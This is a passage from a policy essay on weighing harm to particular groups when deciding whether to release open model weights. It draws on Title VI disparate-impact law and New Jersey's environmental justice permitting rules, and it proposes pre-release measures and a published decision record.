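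The Department of Justice still accepts data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination, but it rejected the argument that a disparate-impact rule helps to uncover such discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury sees a conflict between the repeal and guidance from July 2025, in which the attorney general recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Measuring who is harmed therefore remains proper, but the repeal removes an organisation's liability for a harmful policy that it cannot justify or could have replaced.

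### A voluntary test for developers

Title VI never covered most releases of model weights. It binds recipients of federal assistance, which include public schools and many hospitals, police departments and transport agencies, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact Fact Sheet* (2025). A company that only sells AI services to the government is not usually a recipient, and a Chinese developer with no US grants is not one. A university that trained a model with a federal grant could have been covered, but the repeals have removed the disparate-impact rules of many departments that might have funded it. State laws may still prohibit disparate impact in some settings, as National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) notes for education.

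For most developers, the three steps would therefore be voluntary, which gives them more freedom to choose the groups. Group C resembles a group that Title VI protected, because federal agencies have interpreted national origin to cover limited English proficiency. Title VI did not cover older people or small clinics. A voluntary assessment could cover all these groups.

The constitutional objection is also weaker here. Equal protection restricts governments, and a private developer that compares fraud losses by age or language is not allocating jobs or school places by race. A US agency that required developers to even out harm between racial groups would face the government's current arguments directly. A requirement to reduce severe harm to any group, however the assessor defines the group, would be easier to defend.

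The main weakness of a voluntary test is that developers have an incentive not to use it. If a developer found in writing that a release would harm group C and then released the weights, that document could help victims who later sued under other laws. A developer that never did the analysis would have no such document to disclose.

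## Turning the findings into a release decision

A developer that has estimated the harm to each group still needs a rule for acting on the estimate. New Jersey has the strictest such rule for pollution. Its environmental justice law of September 2020 was the first in the United States to require a regulator to refuse permits because of the burdens a community already bears. The detailed rules took effect in April 2023.

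### How New Jersey decides

The law protects "overburdened communities". A census block group qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of its households have limited English. Baptista, Lam and colleagues calculate in *A Resource Database of Cumulative Impacts Permitting Policies* (2025) that 49% of the state's population lives in such areas. A Wisconsin bill that would require communities to meet several conditions at once would cover less than 6% of that state.

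Covering half the population would make little sense for a grant programme, because each new recipient leaves less for the others. Baptista and colleagues consider a broad definition easier to justify for protection from pollution, since protecting one neighbourhood doesn't take protection away from another.

New Jersey's environmental justice law covers eight types of facility, including large sources of air pollution, incinerators, landfills, scrap-metal yards and the largest sewage plants. It applies when a company seeks a permit to build or expand one of these in an overburdened community, or to renew a major air-pollution permit there. The state's Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) then examines 26 stressors, which its *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025) lists in eight categories.

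| Category | Stressors |
|---|---|
| Concentrated air pollution | Ozone; fine soot; cancer risk from toxic air pollutants with diesel; the same without diesel; other health risks from toxic air pollutants |
| Mobile sources | Cars and lighter trucks; heavy trucks; railways |
| Contaminated sites | Known contaminated sites; restrictions on land with contaminated soil; areas with contaminated groundwater |
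| Waste and scrap | Solid-waste facilities; scrap-metal facilities |
| Water pollution | Surface water; sewers that overflow in heavy rain |
| Possible causes of ill health | Drinking water; potential lead exposure; lack of open space; lack of trees; paved surfaces; flooding |
| Density and proximity | Emergency planning sites; sites with air permits; sites with permits to discharge into water |
| Social conditions | Unemployment; education |

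The agency compares each stressor in a community with the state or county median for communities that are not overburdened, whichever is lower. A value above that median counts as adverse. The agency then counts the community's adverse stressors. If the total is higher than the comparison area's, the agency treats the community as subject to adverse cumulative stressors.

Counting the stressors above the median avoids some of the problems with California's composite score. Nobody has to choose weights or decide whether to add or multiply, and an applicant can see which stressors produced the result. But the count doesn't reflect how far above the median each stressor is. A stressor just above the median counts as much as one at ten times the median, and if soot doubles in a community already above the median for it, the count stays the same. A value above the median isn't necessarily dangerous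 either, since about half of the comparison communities are above it.

Industry groups objected that the method would always compare cities with rural areas. The agency replied that using only the county median would give less protection in heavily industrial counties, where neighbouring areas are also polluted, and using only the state median would give less protection in the rural south. It chose the lower of the two so that neither kind of community would be less protected.

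The applicant must prepare an impact statement describing the existing stressors, what the facility would add and how the applicant could avoid adding it. The applicant presents the statement at a public hearing in the community after 60 days' notice, accepts comments for at least 60 days and answers all of them in writing. The other permit deadlines are paused until this process is complete.

The agency must refuse a permit for a new facility that would contribute to cumulative stressors higher than those elsewhere, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. It cannot refuse an expansion or a renewal on these grounds, but it can impose conditions. The company must propose measures in a fixed order. It must first avoid adding to any stressor, then minimise on site whatever it can't avoid. After that it must reduce the same stressors elsewhere in the community, then other stressors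 there, and finally provide some net environmental benefit.

### Why jobs do not count

The exception for a compelling public interest is narrow. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Compelling public interest* (2023), the facility must primarily serve an essential environmental, health or safety need of people in the overburdened community. It must be necessary for that need, and there must be no reasonable alternative outside the community. The agency may consider strong support or opposition from residents. A project to stop sewers overflowing into local streets might qualify.

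The rules exclude all economic benefits. Two industry groups, one for scrap recyclers and one for construction, called this arbitrary because unemployment is one of the 26 stressors the state counts, and a plant that hired local people would reduce it. The agency replied that it could not reliably quantify or enforce promises of jobs, that the jobs might go to people from elsewhere, and that a plant outside the community could employ its residents just as well. It also wanted to stop companies from using a small local benefit as a pretext for projects that mainly serve people outside the community.

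The first reason is the most convincing. A company can promise 200 local jobs before it gets a permit and hire 20 people afterwards, and by then the plant is running.

### The court challenge and the first results

On 5 January 2026, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court rejected the industry groups' challenge on every point (*In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, 2026). It found that the legislature had given the agency wide discretion and had chosen not to require it to balance health against economic growth, although some other environmental laws do require this.

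The state Supreme Court agreed in July to hear a further appeal. *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes the four parts of the rules under review.

- The rules cover facilities in areas with no residents if those areas border an overburdened community. The industry groups argue that an area without residents cannot meet any of the law's conditions. The agency replies that a plant next to a community can affect it as much as one inside it.
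- The rules treat a facility that operated without a required permit as new, which exposes it to refusal. The recyclers' association argues that a yard that has run for decades is not new. The agency does not want to reward owners who avoided oversight.
- New or expanded major sources of air pollution may have to use the most effective control technology that is technically workable, whatever it costs. The construction group argues that only the legislature can set such a standard.
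- The agency issued its online map and technical guidance without the formal procedure for making rules. The construction group says the map is binding in practice, because in March 2026 the agency told applicants to use its updated data.

The court is not reviewing the exclusion of economic benefits, so the exclusion will stand whatever the court decides. The rules also remain in force during the appeal.

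There is little evidence yet of how the law changes decisions. The NJBIA, a business association that opposes the rules, said in January 2026 that only two applications had completed the process in more than two years. It blames unclear standards and deadlines for a "chilling effect" on business. That could explain the low number, but companies may also be choosing other locations, which is one of the law's aims. Two cases are too few to show how often the agency refuses a permit or whether residents' health has improved.

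The best-known case predates the rules, and the agency decided it under an earlier administrative order. A sewage plant in Newark lost power during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and released hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. Its operator wanted to build a gas-fired backup power plant in the Ironbound, a neighbourhood that already had three power plants and the state's largest waste incinerator. After a four-year review, the agency approved the backup plant in July 2024 with 11 special conditions, including a compliance report every six months, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

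Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law* reported in March 2026 that a community organisation was challenging the permit and that two judges had halted construction. The dispute shows that the exception is hard to apply even when the need is real, because a sewage spill and another power plant would both harm the same neighbourhood.

### Weaker laws in other states

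By late 2024, eight states had laws or regulations requiring agencies to consider cumulative impacts when they issue permits, but only New Jersey and Massachusetts had adopted the detailed rules needed to apply them. Baptista and colleagues regard the duty to refuse a permit as the most important difference between these policies.

| State | When the agency must refuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
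| New Jersey | A new facility would add to cumulative stressors that are already higher than elsewhere | Exception for a compelling public interest in the community |
| New York | A new facility would add more than a minimal amount of pollution to a disproportionate burden | For renewals, only if the burden would increase significantly |
| Minnesota | The permit would have a substantial adverse impact | The company can sign a community benefit agreement instead; only some counties and cities are covered |
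| Massachusetts | Never on the basis of the cumulative analysis | The agency may refuse only if toxic air pollutants exceed a risk limit |

Minnesota's exception lets a company obtain a permit by promising the community something in return. Critics ask who is entitled to sign on a neighbourhood's behalf, and why its residents should give up clean air for amenities that richer places get anyway. Massachusetts requires companies to write a cumulative analysis, but that analysis alone cannot stop a project. A developer would be doing much the same if it assessed the harm to each group, published the results and released the weights regardless.

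### What carries over to model weights

Nobody has applied New Jersey's rule to a model, so this is an analogy. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit all three options in the fraud example, because Group C already has the highest rate of serious losses and even hosted access would add 20 per 100,000 people. New York's allowance for minimal additions is a better starting point, provided someone other than the developer decides what counts as minimal.

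The disparate-impact test's requirement to look for an alternative also works well for release decisions. The assessor would ask whether hosted access could meet the same need.

Excluding economic benefits works poorly for decisions about releasing weights. A company that cannot build in the Ironbound can build elsewhere and the region still gets its jobs, but refusing to release weights removes the benefits of publication for everybody, because the developer has nowhere else to publish them. An assessor should therefore count economic benefits but require evidence of who receives them.

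New Jersey can be lenient with existing plants because it can review them again at each permit renewal. Hosted access allows the same approach because the developer can tighten the safeguards every month. Releasing weights is irreversible, so the developer must meet any condition on the model itself before release. Later conditions can bind only the developer, for example by requiring it to report on misuse or pay for a helpline.

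A permit also binds the company that runs the plant, and inspectors can locate that company. People who misuse a published model hold no such permit, and the developer can influence them only through what it builds into the model before release. The rest of the protection has to come from banks, platforms, police and potential victims.

The court case suggests that any law on model releases would have to define when a modified model counts as new. New Jersey treats an existing plant as new if a change in its use adds to a stressor, and a similar rule could cover an update that makes a published model fluent in group C's languages. The dispute over the map suggests that a government should adopt the list of groups and the method of measurement through a formal procedure, or developers will challenge them later.

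### Measures to take before publication

New Jersey's order of measures (avoid, minimise, then help the community in other ways) also suits the choices open to a developer.

Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to avoidance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models kept their other abilities. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

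Filtering protects the whole population against a few catastrophic misuses that depend on specialised knowledge. It does little for group C, because a fraudster needs only fluent, persuasive writing, and a model learns to write a fake message from a bank from the same text that teaches it to write a genuine one. It also does little for women targeted with deepfakes, because the attacker supplies the photographs.

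Developers can also try to build safeguards that resist removal. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method withstood thousands of steps of retraining, but Qi and colleagues then broke it with small changes to the attack. These safeguards may still stop someone with little skill who wants sexual images of a former partner. But the protection lasts only until a more skilled person posts a copy without the safeguards, which may take just days for a popular model.

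Offering hosted access first gives the developer a chance to see how people misuse the model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. Hosted access did not prevent these attacks, but it let the company close the accounts and build a new detection tool. A developer could also record which languages and targets misusers choose, and revise its estimates of the harm to each group before deciding whether to publish the weights. The estimates would still understate the harm from attackers who avoid hosted models because they know the company is watching.

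Delay alone achieves less. If the developer in the fraud example waited six months before publishing the full weights, group C would avoid about 5,000 serious losses. After that, harm would occur at the same rate as without the delay, unless somebody had used the time to improve the defences.

Developers can use that time to give defenders early access. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair known flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully repaired only about 54% of them within the year. Two weeks therefore mainly helps software makers and large companies with security staff. A small clinic needs more time and someone to install the repairs. For fraud, the useful partners would be banks and phone companies, which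 could use the model to produce thousands of fake messages in group C's languages and train their filters on them.

A compensation fund helps people after the harm. The closest working example is a British rule of October 2024 that makes banks reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the first nine months, victims got back about 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected the fraud. That exception should help many people in groups B and C.

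The British rule works because a bank can identify each payment without knowing what software the criminal used. A fund for harm from models would also have to compensate victims without knowing which model was involved, since they can almost never prove it. If the average serious loss were $10,000, covering the 27,000 added cases under option 1 would cost the fund $270 million a year, and a developer earns nothing from copies it gives away.

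None of these measures alone would make option 1 safe for group C. The most promising plan is to begin with hosted access, give banks and helplines early access during that period, and publish the weights only if tests show that their defences work in the group's languages. This could still end in a decision not to publish.

### Who gains from open weights

The assessor also needs to estimate the benefits for each group, because an assessment that counted only harm would always favour keeping the weights private. The fair measure is the marginal benefit, meaning what people gain from publication that they would not get from hosted access.

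Researchers have the clearest case for releasing weights, because many safety experiments involve changing a model's weights or examining its internal workings, and hosted access rarely permits either. If developers stopped publishing weights, researchers outside the large companies would have to work on older models, and their results might not apply to the models people use.

Small firms gain mainly from lower prices and from being able to adapt a model. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Nagle and Yue estimated that open models cost about 87% less to use than closed ones and usually reach at least 90% of their performance, but account for only about 20% of use. Nagle and Yue also estimated that switching could save about $25 billion a year. That figure assumes that customers could switch without much trouble, and the low share of use suggests that many can't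 or don't want to.

Published weights offer poorer countries independence from foreign companies that may raise prices or refuse to serve them. However, running the largest models takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which is beyond most rural hospitals and schools, so they would have to rent access from a local company. They would still benefit if several companies competed to offer it, but someone nearby would need to have the hardware.

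Speakers of less-used languages may lose the most if developers withhold weights, because large companies have little commercial reason to serve them. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba for Southeast Asian languages. In September 2025 Swiss universities published Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Local teams could not easily have done this work through hosted access, which at best allows limited retraining on the company's terms.

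In the fraud example, group C may therefore both gain the most and suffer the most from publication. The assessor should not simply subtract the harm from the gain, because a student who gets a free tutor in her own language and a pensioner who loses his savings are both in group C, and her gain does not compensate him. But the group's members have a better claim than the developer to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, and some may prefer the risk to having a worse model than everyone else. A developer that withholds the weights for their protection without consulting them could worsen their disadvantage.

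### The argument that others will publish anyway

Developers often argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because a competitor will soon publish one as good. If a competitor would do so, part of the harm would have happened anyway, and the assessor should not attribute that part to the release.

Suppose a comparable model would appear six months after the release. Under option 1, only the first six months of added harm are then attributable to the developer, or 13,500 of the 27,000 cases in the first year. The table also shows what happens if the competitor's model is like the one in option 2, stronger in the main language and weaker in others.

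| Attributable cases in the first year | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No competitor | 7,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| Comparable model after six months | 3,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 13,500 |
| Model weaker in other languages after six months | 3,500 | 5,000 | 8,600 | 17,100 |

With a fully comparable competitor, the total number of added cases halves but their distribution doesn't change, so group C still suffers 37% of them. If the competitor's model is weaker in group C's languages, and criminals use whichever model works better against each group, the group's share rises to 50% because criminals who target it would keep using the first developer's model. A competitor's model is therefore comparable only if it can be used to do the same harm to the same people. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking is no evidence about fluency in a less-used language.

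The argument also applies to benefits. If a similar model would appear in six months anyway, researchers and small firms would then get most of what this release offers them. A developer who halves the estimated harm for this reason must also reduce the estimated benefit.

Small contributions from many developers still add up. Under New Jersey's law, which deals with the same problem, the test is whether a new plant would "cause or contribute to" the combined burden. A company gains nothing by pointing out that another would build there instead, because the other company would need a permit too. No authority has that control over every model developer in the world, so if a developer in California withholds a model, one in Beijing may still publish its own.

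Both sides are partly right, because the figure to use depends on who is deciding. A single developer should use the attributable figure, since that is the harm its decision changes. A government that can bind several developers, or a group of developers negotiating a common rule, should use the total. Both should give less weight to a competitor's predicted release than to a model people can already download, because competitors change their plans. A developer that argues a competitor will release a similar model anyway could be asked to name that model, give evidence for its release date, and wait until it appears if the delay would do little harm.

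### A decision record

The assessor's findings are of little use if nobody can see how they affected the decision. New Jersey publishes each impact statement with the agency's decision. A developer could do something similar in a short record, finished before publication. The right-hand column shows how that record might look if the developer in the fraud example decided to begin with hosted access.

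| Part of the record | Entry in the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Added harm by group | 5 serious losses per 100,000 people a year in group A, 15 in group B and 20 in group C, with a range for each |
| Benefits by group | Translation and tutoring for group C; no local use by hospitals that must keep data on their own machines |
| Alternatives rejected | Option 1, because it would add 200 losses per 100,000 in group C; option 2, because it would harm every group more than hosted access |
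| Assumptions about competitors | No published model known to be as fluent in group C's languages; check again in three months |
| Objections and replies | Comments from migrant associations, charities for older people, banks and hospitals, each with a written answer |
| Conditions for publishing later | Bank filters catch an agreed share of test messages in each of the group's main languages |
| Monitoring | Monthly fraud reports by age and language, with the name of the body that collects them |

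People who object to a release need some power to affect it. In New Jersey anybody may comment and the company must reply in writing, but the agency decides. A developer that decides on its own release has no such check. It could let the standing panel proposed earlier for choosing the groups delay the release by, say, 60 days when the panel finds a serious gap in the record. The developer would have to use that time to answer the objection, and the fixed limit would prevent the panel from blocking the release indefinitely. Some details, such as a method for getting around a safeguard, should go only to the panel and the defenders who need them.

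Monitoring could detect a rise in harm with one or two months of data, but only if the complaint form asked for the victim's language. If the developer published the full weights, serious losses in group C would rise from about 1,667 a month to 2,500. If a fifth of victims reported them, monthly reports would rise from about 333 to 500, while chance alone typically moves that figure by about 18. It would take longer to establish that the model was the cause.

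The record should also state in advance what the developer will do if losses exceed a set level, so that monitoring leads to action. The developer could pay for helplines and better filters, warn banks about the methods criminals are using, and keep the next version hosted instead of releasing its weights.

### Who could require an assessment

New Jersey can require an impact statement because no company may build without a permit. The United States has no equivalent permit for publishing a model, but the federal government gained some influence over releases in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That month,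 however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

Officials could ask for a decision record as part of this early access. Thirty days would be enough to read the record but not to carry out the consultation it requires, since New Jersey allows 60 days for comments alone. The current administration is unlikely to ask for one, given its policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability, though it might accept a record that covered small hospitals and older people but left out race. A voluntary framework also gives officials no leverage over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from abroad.

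The European Union has firmer powers under the AI Act. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and, since August 2026, can fine their providers or restrict a model's availability in the EU. These powers also cover foreign developers that offer their models there. The Commission could ask developers to include findings by group in the reports they already submit under the code of practice, but it would have to ask before release.

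US states are another possibility. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The legislature could extend the report to cover severe harm to particular groups. Such a law might not reach small developers or those that publish from abroad, but a platform that distributes weights could ask all of them for a record before listing a model. Platforms have a commercial reason to be lenient because developers can take their files to a competitor, so the requirement would work best if the largest platforms adopted it together.
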